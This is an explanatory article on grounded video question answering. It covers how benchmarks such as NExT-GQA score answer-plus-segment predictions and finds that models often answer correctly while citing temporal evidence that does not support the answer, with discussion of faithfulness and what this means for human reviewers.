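# Correct video question answers without correct temporal evidence

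## What grounded video question answering asks of a model

In video question answering (VideoQA), a model receives a video and a question about it and returns an answer. In grounded VideoQA, the model must also give the start and end times of the part of the video that supports the answer. For example, a 40-second home video shows a baby who topples over on the grass at second 14, cries, and ends up in its mother's arms. Asked why the baby cried, the model correctly answers that it fell, but cites seconds 30 to 36 as evidence. Those six seconds show only the mother rocking the crying baby, so a viewer who saw nothing else could not tell whether the baby had fallen, was tired or had lost a toy.

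This case is invented, but it closely resembles one in *NExT-QA* (2021), a benchmark by Xiao, Shang and colleagues of questions about everyday videos. In that item, a toddler in red cries at the end of a video, and the right answer to "why" is that he fell backwards. Such questions are awkward to ground because the question refers to one moment (the crying) and the answer lies in another. *Can I Trust Your Answer?* (2023), which introduced the NExT-GQA benchmark, uses a similar example of a baby that falls and cries. A model has to find the crying and then adjust the segment to include the fall. NExT-GQA's annotators had to mark the answer when it did not coincide in time with the event in the question.

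### What the model receives

A video-language model takes video frames and text as input and produces text or a choice among answers. A phone records about 1,200 frames in 40 seconds, but the model usually gets only a few dozen of them. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Video Large Language Models* (2026) describes the common design. Software picks the frames, a visual encoder turns them into numerical features, an alignment module converts the features into a form that a language model can process alongside words, and the language model produces the answer.

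The number of frames a model receives depends on the model and on the limit the experimenter sets. *Dense Video Understanding with Gated Residual Tokenization* (2025) lists a maximum of 8 frames for Video-LLaVA and 32 for LLaVA-OneVision, both open models. *Frame Sampling Strategies Matter* (2025), which compares four small models, samples two frames per second up to a maximum of 96, so it samples videos longer than 48 seconds more sparsely. *Caved or Convinced* (2026) uses 8 to 64 frames in its experiments.

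With frames spread evenly over 40 seconds, the model receives one every 1.25 seconds if it gets 32 frames, or one every 5 seconds if it gets 8. If the baby's tumble lasts a second, the chance that a frame shows it is about 80% with 32 frames and 20% with 8. When no frame shows the tumble, a correct answer of "it fell" must come from something else, such as the baby on the ground afterwards or the wording of the question.

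Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Moment-Video*, built a benchmark around this difficulty. For 300 of its questions they timed the events that decide the answer, and 87.7% of the 609 events lasted a second or less. The best of the 34 models they tested answered 39.6% of the benchmark's questions correctly. They chose brief events on purpose, so these figures do not describe video questions in general. Sparse sampling also does not explain all the errors, because in a subset that they audited, models still made errors where human reviewers judged the sampled frames sufficient. On NExT-GQA, by contrast, missing frames explain very little. *Can I Trust Your Answer?* reports that the 32 frames per video used in the experiments there cover almost all of the labelled content.

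Models also differ in the timing information they receive. Some of the nine models in *Caved or Convinced* receive only a list of frames, whereas LLaVA-Video-7B also gets each frame's time in a text instruction and Molmo2-8B gets it through the video's metadata. A model given only the list has to work out an interval such as "seconds 30 to 36" from the frames' positions in it.

### An answer from a list, and a segment to go with it

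Most work on grounded VideoQA uses multiple choice. Each question in NExT-QA has five options, so random guessing scores 20%. To get plausible wrong options, Xiao and colleagues found the 50 most similar questions in the dataset, took their answers as candidates, discarded those too close to the right answer or too remote from it, and checked the results by hand. Multiple choice is easy to score, but it allows answers that depend little on the video. For example, when a question describes a boy who picks up a present and moves to the sofa, the option "unwrap it" is tempting even without the video. *Can I Trust Your Answer?* adds that some wrong options mention things that never appear in the video, which makes them easy to rule out.

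Asking for a segment as well is meant to limit such shortcuts, and it gives the evaluator a second thing to score. But a model can still choose an option based on its wording and then look for a moment that fits. The same paper argues that asking for a segment would largely prevent or discourage these shortcuts, which seems too hopeful as a general claim.

This literature uses three different kinds of segment. A labelled segment is the start and end time that human annotators marked as the evidence for the correct answer. A cited segment is one that the model states. An attention-derived segment is one that researchers infer from the model's attention weights, the internal numbers that set how strongly each part of the input affects the next step of the computation. The segment in the opening example is a cited segment because the model stated the times.

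### Correct, supported, faithful

A grounded answer can be good in three separate ways. The answer can be correct. The segment can support the answer, meaning that someone who sees only that segment can tell the answer is right. The segment can also be faithful, meaning that the model based its answer on that segment. The table shows five invented cases for the baby video.

| Answer | What the cited segment shows | What the answer rested on | Correct | Supported | Faithful |
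|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It fell | Baby in its mother's arms | Wording of the question | Yes | No | No |
| It fell | The fall | Wording of the question | Yes | Yes | No |
| It fell | Baby on the grass, crying | That segment | Yes | No | Yes |
| A dog scared it | A dog trotting past | That segment | No | No | Yes |
| It was hungry | The fall | Wording of the question | No | No | No |

Support, defined this way, implies correctness, because nobody can tell that a wrong answer is right, but a correct answer may lack support. The hungry baby example comes closest to support without correctness, since the model cites exactly the right moment but answers wrongly. *Can I Trust Your Answer?* notes that real models also sometimes ground a question correctly and still answer it wrongly. Its failure cases also include correct answers with badly placed segments, such as "grass" and "snow", which were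 visible throughout the video, so the models could answer without locating anything.

The word "faithful" comes from research on explaining language models. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithful explanations, which accurately reflect how the model reached its output, from plausible ones, which convince people. An explanation can be either without being the other, and they consider plausible but unfaithful potentially the worst combination. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning.

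Two of their rules for measuring faithfulness carry over directly to video. The measure should not rely on human judgement of an explanation's quality, because anyone who could tell whether the explanation was faithful would already understand the model and not need the explanation. It also should not rely on human-provided answers or labels, because wrong predictions have explanations too (the dog case above is faithful and wrong). The overlap between a cited segment and a labelled one therefore measures whether the model points where people would point, not whether it is faithful. This overlap is a fair stand-in for support, but an imperfect one, because an unlabelled part of the video might show the answer equally well.

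This matters for oversight, meaning the checking of a model's work by a person or another model. A reviewer can easily watch all of a 40-second clip, but with a week of camera footage or thousands of clips a day, the reviewer may have only the answer and the cited segment to go on. Watching the segment shows whether it supports the answer, but not whether the citation is faithful, meaning that the model actually based its answer on that segment. Even if the cited segments reliably helped reviewers catch errors, that would not establish faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever its output is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with it, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the system works. Similarly, a video model that cited the true moment when right and a blank wall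 when wrong would help reviewers catch errors, but its segments would not show where its answers came from. Reviewers need to know that to decide how far to trust later answers whose segments they don't have time to watch.

### Necessity and sufficiency

If looking at a segment cannot reveal whether the answer depended on it, changing the input might. Evidence is necessary if removing it changes the answer, and sufficient if the answer survives when only that evidence is kept. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for models that mark the passages of text behind their outputs, turned these ideas into two scores. Let $x$ be the whole input, $r$ the evidence that the model marked, and $m(x)_j$ the probability that the model gives to the answer $j$ it originally chose. Then

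$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = m(x)_j - m(r)_j$$

Comprehensiveness, a graded measure of necessity, is the drop in the probability of the model's answer when the evidence is removed. A high value suggests that the evidence mattered. Sufficiency is the drop when everything except the evidence is removed, so a low value suggests that the evidence was enough to support the answer. Both scores can detect effects too small to change the answer.

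Suppose the baby model gives "it fell" a probability of 0.80 on the full video, 0.78 with the cited segment blacked out, and 0.79 with the cited segment alone. A model that ignores the video and answers from the wording would stay near 0.80 with any segment, so it would also get a sufficiency score as good as the 0.01 here. The low comprehensiveness score, 0.02, is ambiguous too. The model may never have used the cited segment, or it may have used it but found the same content elsewhere when the segment was blacked out. Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy (2026), in *Does the Model Use What It Cites?*, raise this second ambiguity about their own masking tests on small video models. They also stress that a citation can be checkable and relevant even if the answer doesn't depend on it.

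Tests that erase part of the input also rest on what Jacovi and Goldberg call the linearity assumption, which holds that some parts of the input matter more than others and that their contributions are independent. They describe this assumption without endorsing it. Frames of an event violate it. For example, recognizing that a baby fell takes both a frame of the baby upright and a later frame of the baby on the ground, since neither shows a fall by itself. Jacovi and Goldberg also doubt that any explanation will be strictly faithful, and call for judging faithfulness by degree instead of as a yes or no, perhaps differently for each task or even each input.

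Experiments on text show that evidence can agree more closely with people's choices yet have less influence on the model. On MultiRC, a reading-comprehension dataset, DeYoung and colleagues ranked words by importance using several methods and scored each ranking for agreement with the words people had marked and for comprehensiveness. Ranking by attention gave an agreement of 0.244 and a comprehensiveness of 0.036. LIME, a method that perturbs the input and measures how the output changes, gave a lower agreement, 0.208, but a much higher comprehensiveness, 0.213. A random ranking scored 0.029 on comprehensiveness, so erasing the words ranked highest by attention had hardly more effect than erasing words at random. On another dataset, e-SNLI, LIME led on both scores, but the MultiRC result is reason enough not to infer one property from the other, especially for segments derived from attention.

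### From TVQA to NExT-GQA

Video question answering datasets included time labels before researchers worried about faithfulness. Lei, Yu and colleagues (2018), in *TVQA*, collected 152,545 five-option questions on clips of 60 to 90 seconds from six television shows, and had the question writers mark the start and end of the part needed for each answer. People who saw only the question and the options still got 32.6% right, which the researchers attributed to prior knowledge of the shows. Lei, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *TVQA+*, had workers tighten the marked times for one of the shows, to an average of 7.2 seconds, and trained a model on them. The model answered 74.8% of the test questions correctly, but on only 22.2% did it also predict a span that overlapped the labelled one well enough. A version with subtitles and no video reached 20.1% on that joint score, and a version with video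 and no subtitles reached 2.8%, so most of the evidence the model located was dialogue. NExT-QA (2021) used home videos averaging 44 seconds, without dialogue as a source, and its questions were about causes and sequences of actions, with answers visible on screen. It had no time labels, so a model could score well without anyone learning which moments its answers came from. NExT-GQA (2023) added start and end times to the validation and test questions of NExT-QA but not to the training questions, so models had to find the evidence without having been trained on labelled times.

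## How NExT-GQA scores a grounded answer and what it found

### The questions and their time labels

After training on sample annotations, thirty undergraduates spent about two months marking evidence for NExT-GQA. They labelled 10,531 segments for 8,911 question-answer pairs in 1,557 videos, all from the validation and test sets of NExT-QA. The test set, on which *Can I Trust Your Answer?* reports most of its results, has 5,553 questions about 990 videos. Its labelled segments average 6.7 seconds, and its videos average 39.5 seconds.

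NExT-QA has causal questions (why, how), temporal questions (what happened before, during or after something) and descriptive questions (what, who, where). NExT-GQA leaves out the descriptive questions. Most of them are about the whole video, such as what event it shows, or have an answer that is visible almost throughout, so no short segment stands out as the evidence. *Addressing Blind Guessing* (2024), a study of selection bias in multiple-choice VideoQA, reports that the resulting test set is 56.69% causal and 43.31% temporal questions.

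The researchers kept 8,911 of the 11,378 causal and temporal question-answer pairs they started with, a loss of 22%. One reason is that they told annotators to skip any question whose answer was visible through the entire video. Causal questions seem to have been dropped more often than temporal ones. They make up about 63% of the causal and temporal questions in the full NExT-QA test set, going by the shares in *Addressing Blind Guessing*, but 57% in NExT-GQA. To keep annotators from skipping too freely, the researchers paid them for each segment they marked.

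According to the instructions in the appendix of *Can I Trust Your Answer?*, a label should also cover the whole stretch of video that shows the answer, plus enough context to make sense of the question. If the evidence occurs several times, annotators should mark every occurrence. At least two people marked each pair, and their versions were then checked and refined into the final label.

About 90% of the questions have a single segment. The segments are spread fairly evenly across the beginning, middle and end of the videos, so a model gains little by always choosing the same third. About 46% of the segments apply to only one question, so a model that chooses the same moment for every question about a video will often be wrong.

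### Scoring the overlap

Let $P$ be the predicted segment, $G$ the labelled one, and $|\cdot|$ a duration in seconds. NExT-GQA uses two measures of overlap, intersection over union (IoU) and intersection over prediction (IoP):

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|P \cap G|}{|P \cup G|} \qquad\qquad \text{IoP} = \frac{|P \cap G|}{|P|}$$

IoU is high only if the predicted and labeled segments nearly coincide. IoP is the share of the predicted segment that lies inside the labeled one. *Universal Video Temporal Grounding with Generative Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2025) gives both formulas and describes IoP as a measure of precision. It pairs IoP with a measure of recall, the share of the labeled segment that the prediction covers. NExT-GQA does not report this recall measure.

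The benchmark's main score, Acc@GQA, combines the segment with the answer. Over $N$ questions, with $\hat{a}_i$ the model's answer to question $i$ and $a_i$ the right one,

$$\text{Acc@GQA} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\hat{a}_i = a_i]\cdot\mathbf{1}[\text{IoP}_i \geq 0.5]$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not. Acc@QA is the same sum without the IoP condition, and IoP@0.5 is the same sum without the answer condition. If a question has several labelled segments, the one that overlaps most with the prediction counts.

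Suppose the label in a 40-second video runs from second 12 to second 19. Four possible predictions score as follows.

| Predicted segment | Length | Overlap with label | IoP | IoU | IoP ≥ 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14–16 s | 2 s | 2 s | 1.0 | 0.29 | Yes |
| 11–21 s | 10 s | 7 s | 0.70 | 0.70 | Yes |
| 10–30 s | 20 s | 7 s | 0.35 | 0.35 | No |
| 0–40 s (whole video) | 40 s | 7 s | 0.175 | 0.175 | No |

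IoP and IoU are equal whenever the prediction contains the whole label, because the union is then the prediction itself. They differ most when a short prediction lies within the label. The two-second prediction has a perfect IoP but would fail a test that required an IoU of 0.5.

With a single labelled segment, a prediction meets the IoP threshold of 0.5 exactly when it is no more than twice as long as the label and its midpoint lies inside the label. The 10-second prediction passes because it meets the length limit and its midpoint is at second 16. The 20-second prediction fails both conditions because it is longer than 14 seconds and its midpoint is at second 20.

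The length condition is harder to meet when the label is short. A prediction can be at most four seconds long for a two-second label, but up to 30 seconds for a 15-second one. A method in *Long-to-Short Video Evidence Reasoning for Grounded Question Answering* (2026) reached an Acc@GQA of 70.1% on NExT-GQA questions with long labelled evidence and 23.1% on those with short evidence, although its Acc@QA differed by only five points (80.4% and 75.4%). Brief events are also harder to find, so the scoring rule may not account for the whole difference. But average Acc@GQA depends heavily on the mix of label lengths, which makes benchmarks with different mixes hard to compare.

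### Why IoP, and what it lets through

The researchers chose IoP because they think any frame or moment that is enough to tell the answer should count as a valid grounding, even if it doesn't cover the whole event. If the labelled seven seconds show a baby wobbling, falling and starting to cry, a prediction that covers only the fall gives a reviewer the evidence they need. IoU would penalize that prediction for leaving out the rest.

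The results of the human study also support a lenient rule. People answered 10% of the test questions and marked the evidence themselves. Their segments had an IoP of at least 0.5 on 86.2% of the questions, but an IoU of at least 0.5 on only 70.3%. An IoU rule would have counted almost 30% of their segments as misses, probably in large part because people disagree about exactly where an event begins and ends.

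However, IoP doesn't measure whether a prediction shows enough to support the answer. A half-second prediction inside the labeled segment scores 1.0 even if it shows only the baby standing before the fall. The IoP threshold can also reject a prediction that does support the answer, such as a 20-second segment that contains the entire fall.

Short predictions also pass fairly often by luck, which affects how the models' scores should be judged. The random baseline in *Can I Trust Your Answer?* always picks the same answer option and returns the whole video as evidence. This evidence passes only if the label covers at least half the video, which happens for 8.7% of the questions. The baseline's mean IoP, 21.1%, is the average share of a video that the label covers.

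A very short window at a random point in the video would do much better. It passes whenever it lands inside the labelled segment, so its pass rate is roughly the labelled share of the video, about 20%. I calculated this figure from the published averages; the researchers did not run this baseline. By the midpoint rule, somewhat longer random windows would have about the same chance if they are less than twice as long as the label. Comparing a model that predicts short segments with 8.7% therefore makes it look better at locating evidence than it is.

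### How the researchers obtained the segments

Most of the models in the original comparison only chose an answer option and gave no times, so the researchers derived time segments from the models' attention. Because the models did not output these segments themselves, a badly placed one is not a false claim about where the answer came from.

The procedure depended slightly on the type of model. What the researchers call a dual architecture encodes the video and the text separately and compares the results at the end. For these models, they used the weights with which the model pools the video's frames into a summary. A stacked architecture processes video and text together in one transformer. For these models, the researchers averaged the attention from the position where the model makes its prediction.

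The remaining steps were the same. The researchers rescaled the attention values to run from 0 to 1, smoothed them, and took the frame with the highest value as the pivot. They then added frames around it based on their attention values and distance from the pivot, with a distance threshold of 10 seconds. The first and last selected frames gave the start and end times.

The researchers set the attention cut-offs to maximize Acc@GQA and tuned all such settings on the validation set. The models' scores are therefore about as high as this procedure could make them, which strengthens the finding that they were low. But the tuning probably also favoured short segments, since a short segment around the attention peak cannot fail for being too long.

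The scores of VGT (2022), which models the objects in a video and their relations, suggest that its segments were very short. In the version with the RoBERTa text encoder, 26.4% of the segments had an IoP of at least 0.3, 25.3% had an IoP of at least 0.5, and the mean IoP was also 25.3%. Because these numbers are so close, nearly every segment must have been either wholly inside the label or wholly outside it. The mean IoU was only 3.0%. If a quarter of the segments were inside, each of those covered about 12% of its label on average. That is a little under a second of a typical label, and less than the gap between consecutive frames of the 32 that the model received.

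Attention can also fall on the right kind of event at the wrong time. One example in *Can I Trust Your Answer?* asks what a girl did after she took the green ball. She stood up, but she also stood up after taking a red ball, and the attention-derived segment fell on that more conspicuous moment. A model could give the right answer from this segment, and a reviewer who watched it would see the girl stand up, but after taking the red ball.

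For IGV (2022) and SeViLA (2023), the researchers derived the time segment from keyframes, individual frames that the model treats as relevant to the question, rather than from attention. They took the smallest span that enclosed all of a model's keyframes, which can turn good keyframes into a bad segment. If a model picks frames at seconds 5, 14, 16 and 33 and the label runs from 12 to 19, two of the four frames show the evidence, but the 28-second span from 5 to 33 has an IoP of 0.25, so it fails. Low scores for IGV and SeViLA may partly reflect this conversion.

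### The scores

The models in the comparison date from 2022 and 2023, and later ones have scored higher. FrozenBiLM, the best at answering, connects CLIP to a language model of about a billion parameters whose weights stay fixed during training. CLIP is an image encoder trained on captioned pictures. Temp[CLIP] is a simpler dual model that also encodes the frames with CLIP. The table gives percentages for the test set.

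| | Acc@QA | IoP@0.5 | Acc@GQA | Mean IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans (10% of the test data) | 93.3 | 86.2 | 82.1 | 61.2 |
| FrozenBiLM | 69.1 | 22.1 | 15.8 | 7.1 |
| SeViLA | 68.1 | 22.9 | 16.6 | 21.7 |
| Temp[CLIP], with the larger ViT-L encoder | 59.4 | 25.5 | 15.2 | 6.6 |
| VGT with RoBERTa | 55.7 | 25.3 | 14.4 | 3.0 |
| VGT with BERT, an older text encoder | 50.9 | 24.6 | 12.7 | 3.0 |
| IGV | 50.1 | 18.9 | 10.2 | 14.0 |
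| Fixed option and whole video | 20.0 | 8.7 | 1.7 | 21.1 |

All the models answered at least half of the questions correctly, but none gave both a correct answer and a passing segment for more than 17% of them. Choosing the segments was the main obstacle, as the researchers also concluded. Acc@GQA can never exceed IoP@0.5, so FrozenBiLM would have scored only 22.1% even with perfect answers. With its own answers and segments that passed as often as people's did, it would have scored about 60%, assuming correct answers and passing segments were independent.

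The low scores don't depend on the choice of threshold. With an IoP of 0.3 as the pass mark, FrozenBiLM's segments pass on 25.8% of the questions instead of 22.1%, and people's segments pass on 91.7%. With an IoU of 0.5, FrozenBiLM's segments pass on 4.4% and people's on 70.3%.

It is less clear whether the models could locate evidence at all. The researchers say that all of them effectively perform grounded question answering compared with the random baseline, and FrozenBiLM's 22.1% is far above the baseline's 8.7%. But it is only about one percentage point above the 21% or so that a short random window would reach, and that difference is about as large as the sampling error on 5,553 questions. Temp[CLIP] and VGT did a little better, at around 25%. The attention peaks of these models contain only a little information about where the evidence is.

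Mean IoU gives a different ranking, with the whole-video baseline at 21.1%, three times FrozenBiLM's score and about the same as SeViLA's. *Chrono* (2024), which proposes a way to give models timing information, makes a similar comparison using a version of FrozenBiLM with an added grounding module. That version scored only 9.6%. A segment a second or two long can cover only a small part of a seven-second label, so a low mean IoU here partly reflects segment length, and IoP@0.5 better measures whether the segments were in the right place.

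### Correct answers and right segments, counted together

*Can I Trust Your Answer?* defines Acc@GQA as a share of all questions, but its introduction treats FrozenBiLM's 15.8% as a share of correct answers. It states that the model reaches 69% accuracy but that "only 16% of the correctly predicted answers are grounded in the video". By the paper's definition, about 23% of FrozenBiLM's correct answers were grounded (15.8 divided by 69.1), compared with 88% for people (82.1 divided by 93.3). The gap is still very large, but quoting 16% as the share of correct answers that were grounded understates the model's result by almost a third.

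Acc@QA, IoP@0.5 and Acc@GQA together determine how often each combination of right or wrong answer and right or wrong segment occurs. For example, FrozenBiLM's segment passed the IoP@0.5 threshold on 22.1% of questions. Both the segment and the answer were right on 15.8% of questions, so the remaining 6.3% had a right segment and a wrong answer. The first three rows below are percentages of all questions, and the last row is the share of answers in each column that were correct.

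| | FrozenBiLM, segment right | FrozenBiLM, segment wrong | Humans, segment right | Humans, segment wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer correct | 15.8 | 53.3 | 82.1 | 11.2 |
| Answer wrong | 6.3 | 24.6 | 4.1 | 2.6 |
| Total | 22.1 | 77.9 | 86.2 | 13.8 |
| Accuracy | 71.5 | 68.4 | 95.2 | 81.2 |

FrozenBiLM gives the correct answer but the wrong segment for more than half of all the questions. NExT-GQA made it possible to measure how often this happens.

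FrozenBiLM answered 71.5% of the questions correctly when its segment hit the label and 68.4% when it missed. If correct answers and correct segments were independent, the share of questions with both would be the product of their overall rates, 0.691 × 0.221, or 15.3%. The observed share is 15.8%. Those rates would allow any share from 0% to 22.1%, so they don't force it to be close to 15.3%.

For Temp[CLIP], the same calculation gives an expected 15.1%, and the observed figure is 15.2%. Its accuracy was 59.6% when the segment was right and 59.3% when it was wrong. SeViLA has the widest difference in the table above, but it is still small, at 72.5% against 66.8%. A wider difference would make sense for SeViLA because it answers from the keyframes it has picked, so a bad choice of frames can hurt the answer.

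People show a clearer link between finding the labelled moment and answering correctly. They answered 95.2% of questions correctly when they found it and 81.2% when they missed it. The second figure rests on only about 77 of the roughly 555 questions they were given, a tenth of the test set, but it is still reason for caution about the labels. People had the video in front of them, so it seems unlikely that they guessed four answers in five. More probably, they often marked a moment that showed the answer but that the annotators had not labelled, or marked too long a stretch. Some of the models' misses may have the same causes, but the models missed the label on 77.9% of all questions, far too often for this to be the main explanation.

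### What the near-independence leaves open

In these models, whether the attention peak was well placed had almost no relation to whether the answer was right. But the figures can't establish that the answers did not depend on the labelled moments at all.

Two different kinds of model could produce a table like FrozenBiLM's. One answers from the wording of the question and the general look of the scene, so where its attention peaks makes no difference to the answer. The other always answers from the labelled moment, but its attention peaks don't show which frames it used. In both cases, the peaks would fall on the evidence more or less at random, whether or not the answer was right. Telling the two apart takes experiments that change what the model sees, and the researchers' runs without video or with selected frames point towards the first. Xiao, Yao and colleagues (2024) write in *NExT-GQA*,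 the repository with the benchmark's data and code, that the strong answering performance "may largely" come from shortcuts.

Another possibility is that the predicted segment hardly depends on the question. In *What You Ask is What You Ground*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2026) compared the segments that a method predicts for different questions about the same video. The labeled segments for two such questions have an average IoU of 21.3%. For NG+, the grounding method that the NExT-GQA researchers proposed, the predicted segments had an average IoU of 85.7%, so they were almost the same whatever the question was. The overlap between predicted segments also had almost no correlation (0.005) with the overlap between the labeled ones.

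Seo and colleagues trace this to the design of the grounding module. The module receives the question as one token and each frame as another, then pools them all into one summary before predicting a position. With 32 frames, the question is only one of 33 tokens, so its influence is easily lost. Whether the chosen segment is a hit then depends on where the label happens to be rather than on whether the model understood the question, so there is little reason for hits to coincide with correct answers.

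The NG+ results do show near-independence. For FrozenBiLM with NG+, the product of Acc@QA and IoP@0.5 is 16.8%, close to the observed Acc@GQA of 17.5%. But Seo and colleagues did not measure the segments that the original study computed from attention alone, and those come from a different mechanism. Their result therefore makes an insensitive segment a plausible but unconfirmed explanation for the attention-derived scores.

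If questions differ in difficulty, the averages could also make answers and segments look more or less connected than they are. A predicted segment is more likely to pass when the label is long. If questions with long labels were also easier to answer, right segments and right answers would tend to occur together even in a model whose answers didn't depend on the segment. FrozenBiLM's difference of three percentage points is small enough that this effect could account for all of it. If questions with easily located segments were instead harder to answer, the averages would understate a real connection. We can't tell which applies from the published totals, but a breakdown of accuracy by label length and by whether the segment passed would help.

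### Better answers did not bring better segments

Better answering did not close the gap in the comparison between FrozenBiLM and VGT. FrozenBiLM answered 69.1% of the questions correctly, and the two versions of VGT answered 50.9% and 55.7%. But VGT's segments passed more often, on 24.6% and 25.3% of the questions against FrozenBiLM's 22.1%. The researchers suggest that FrozenBiLM relied on its language model's common sense more than on the video, whereas VGT, which was designed for this task and models the video in finer detail, depended more on the visual content.

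The difference in how often the segments passed is small, and it reverses on mean IoU, where FrozenBiLM scored 7.1% and VGT 3.0%, presumably because FrozenBiLM's segments were longer. So the better answerer was not clearly worse at locating evidence. But its segments passed no more often, despite its advantage of 13 to 18 points in answering.

FrozenBiLM's Acc@GQA of 15.8% is higher than VGT's 12.7% and 14.4% only because it answers more questions correctly. A model can rank higher on Acc@GQA without locating the evidence any better, so Acc@GQA is best read together with IoP@0.5.

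Among the dual models, higher answer accuracy went with slightly better segments, both across visual encoders and over the course of training. Temp[Swin], whose encoder was trained on ordinary labelled images, had an Acc@QA of 55.9% and a mean IoP of 23.1%, while Temp[CLIP] with the larger encoder had 59.4% and 25.4%. The researchers found no such trend in the stacked models. They speculate that when video and text share one transformer, attention shifts towards the text because the answer the model must predict is also text.

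An experiment with Video-LLaMA, a larger model built on a 7-billion-parameter language model, comes closer to a controlled test. The researchers ran it on the validation set with two kinds of visual features and kept the language model the same. They derived the segments from the model's prediction scores for each part of the video instead of from attention. With features from CLIP, the model answered 63.3% of the questions correctly and had a mean IoP of 23.0%. With features from a module pretrained on video, it answered 66.0% correctly, but the mean IoP fell to 21.2%. Acc@GQA changed little, from 15.6% to 15.5%.

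## Whether later models and benchmarks show the same gap

### NExT-GQA after 2023

Systems built since 2023 score higher on NExT-GQA, but most of their correct answers still come with a segment that fails. Seo and colleagues compare several of them on the test set. NG+, TimeCraft (2024) and CRA-GQA (2025) are grounding methods that researchers add to an existing model, in this case FrozenBiLM, which answered most accurately in the original comparison. QGAC-TR (2024) and GroundFormer (2026), which Seo and colleagues propose, have their own architectures. All were trained on questions and answers without time labels. Their segments come from attention weights, in most cases combined with a position that a grounding module predicts, and none of the systems output times as text.

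| System | Acc@QA | IoP@0.5 | Acc@GQA | Acc@GQA if independent | Grounded share of correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenBiLM, attention only | 69.1 | 22.1 | 15.8 | 15.3 | 22.9 |
| FrozenBiLM with NG+ | 70.8 | 23.7 | 17.5 | 16.8 | 24.7 |
| FrozenBiLM with TimeCraft | 74.7 | 24.9 | 18.5 | 18.6 | 24.8 |
| FrozenBiLM with CRA-GQA | 70.2 | 25.9 | 18.8 | 18.2 | 26.8 |
| QGAC-TR | 63.6 | 27.7 | 18.3 | 17.6 | 28.8 |
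| GroundFormer | 61.7 | 33.7 | 21.5 | 20.8 | 34.8 |

The last two columns follow from the first three. The grounded share is Acc@GQA divided by Acc@QA.

GroundFormer's segments pass on a third of the questions, whereas very short windows at random points would pass on about a fifth. So it does locate evidence, which was doubtful for FrozenBiLM's attention peaks. It also selects different segments for different questions about the same video. Two such segments have an average IoU of 28.2%, not far from the labels' 21.3%, while CRA-GQA's have 88.9%. But GroundFormer's segments aren't necessarily the right ones, since the overlap between two of them has a correlation of only 0.121 with the overlap between the corresponding labels.

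The link between segment and answer is about as weak as it was in 2023. Every joint rate in the table is within a percentage point of the rate expected if the two were independent. GroundFormer answered 63.8% of the questions correctly when its segment passed and 60.6% when the segment failed. It is designed to link the two by giving an answer option a high score only if frames with high attention support it. In Seo and colleagues' own totals, the answer was right but the segment failed on 40.2% of all questions. This doesn't support their conclusion that, compared with earlier methods, GroundFormer "ensures correct answers are derived from accurately localized temporal evidence".

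Their figures for STAR, a benchmark with programmatically generated questions about 30-second videos, are just as close to what we would see if correct answers and correct grounding were independent, although they present the result as an improvement driven by better grounding. GroundFormer's Acc@GQA on STAR is 30.7%, compared with 30.1% under independence. The score is higher than on NExT-GQA mainly because the labeled segments are longer. They cover about 40% of a video, so a very short window placed at random would pass the grounding test about 40% of the time, while GroundFormer's segments pass 49.3% of the time.

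### Models that state their segments

When a model writes out start and end times, a wrong segment is a wrong citation, not just a misplaced attention peak. *EG-VQA* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested six such video-language models on NExT-GQA, including the paper's own EG-Reasoner, without training them further on it.

| Model | Acc@QA | Acc@GQA | Grounded share of correct answers | Correct answer, failed segment (share of all questions) | Mean IoU |
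|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EG-Reasoner | 78.7 | 23.3 | 29.6 | 55.4 | 32.6 |
| VideoChat-R1-7B | 75.6 | 20.7 | 27.4 | 54.9 | 30.8 |
| Time-R1-7B | 78.4 | 19.4 | 24.7 | 59.0 | 28.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 72.7 | 11.1 | 15.3 | 61.6 | 16.6 |
| TW-GRPO | 74.0 | 10.5 | 14.2 | 63.5 | 17.4 |
| VideoChat-R1.5 | 77.9 | 9.1 | 11.7 | 68.8 | 15.4 |

The top three models all had training aimed at timing, and EG-Reasoner learned from time labels on other videos. The other three have a mean IoU below 21.1%, the score for citing the whole video. Huang and colleagues do not report IoP@0.5 for these models, so we cannot compare their joint rates with the rates expected if correct answers and correct temporal evidence were independent.

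Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general-purpose model, answers more questions correctly than FrozenBiLM did in 2023 but has a lower Acc@GQA. The comparison is a little unfair to Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which had to produce its times unaided, whereas FrozenBiLM's segments came from a procedure tuned for Acc@GQA. Comparing the six models with each other avoids this problem and still shows a gap between answering and grounding. VideoChat-R1.5 is close to the top in correct answers but last in Acc@GQA. On ReXTime, a benchmark of questions that connect events at different times, it gave the most correct answers (65.7%) but again had the lowest joint score (6.3%, against 25.5% for EG-Reasoner).

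EG-Reasoner gives a correct answer with a failing segment on 55.4% of all questions, slightly more than FrozenBiLM's 53.3%, even though its Acc@GQA is higher. Its Acc@GQA is higher because it answers more questions correctly and locates more evidence, but many of the extra correct answers lack a passing segment. GroundFormer has the lowest figure, 40.2%, partly because it answers fewer questions correctly.

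Seo and colleagues call GroundFormer's 21.5% the state of the art, but their comparison omits models that state their times. EG-Reasoner scored higher, at 23.3%. The long-to-short evidence method from the previous section scored about as high on questions with short evidence and three times as high on those with long evidence, so its average is probably above every score in these tables.

### Half an hour of video

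A cited segment saves a reviewer little work when the whole video lasts 40 seconds. In *CG-BENCH*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) moved the task to videos of 10 to 80 minutes, with an average of 27 minutes. Annotators wrote 12,129 multiple-choice questions about 1,219 videos and marked the evidence, which the paper calls clues. The labelled evidence for a question lasts about 23 seconds, or 1.4% of an average video, compared with about a fifth of the video in NExT-GQA.

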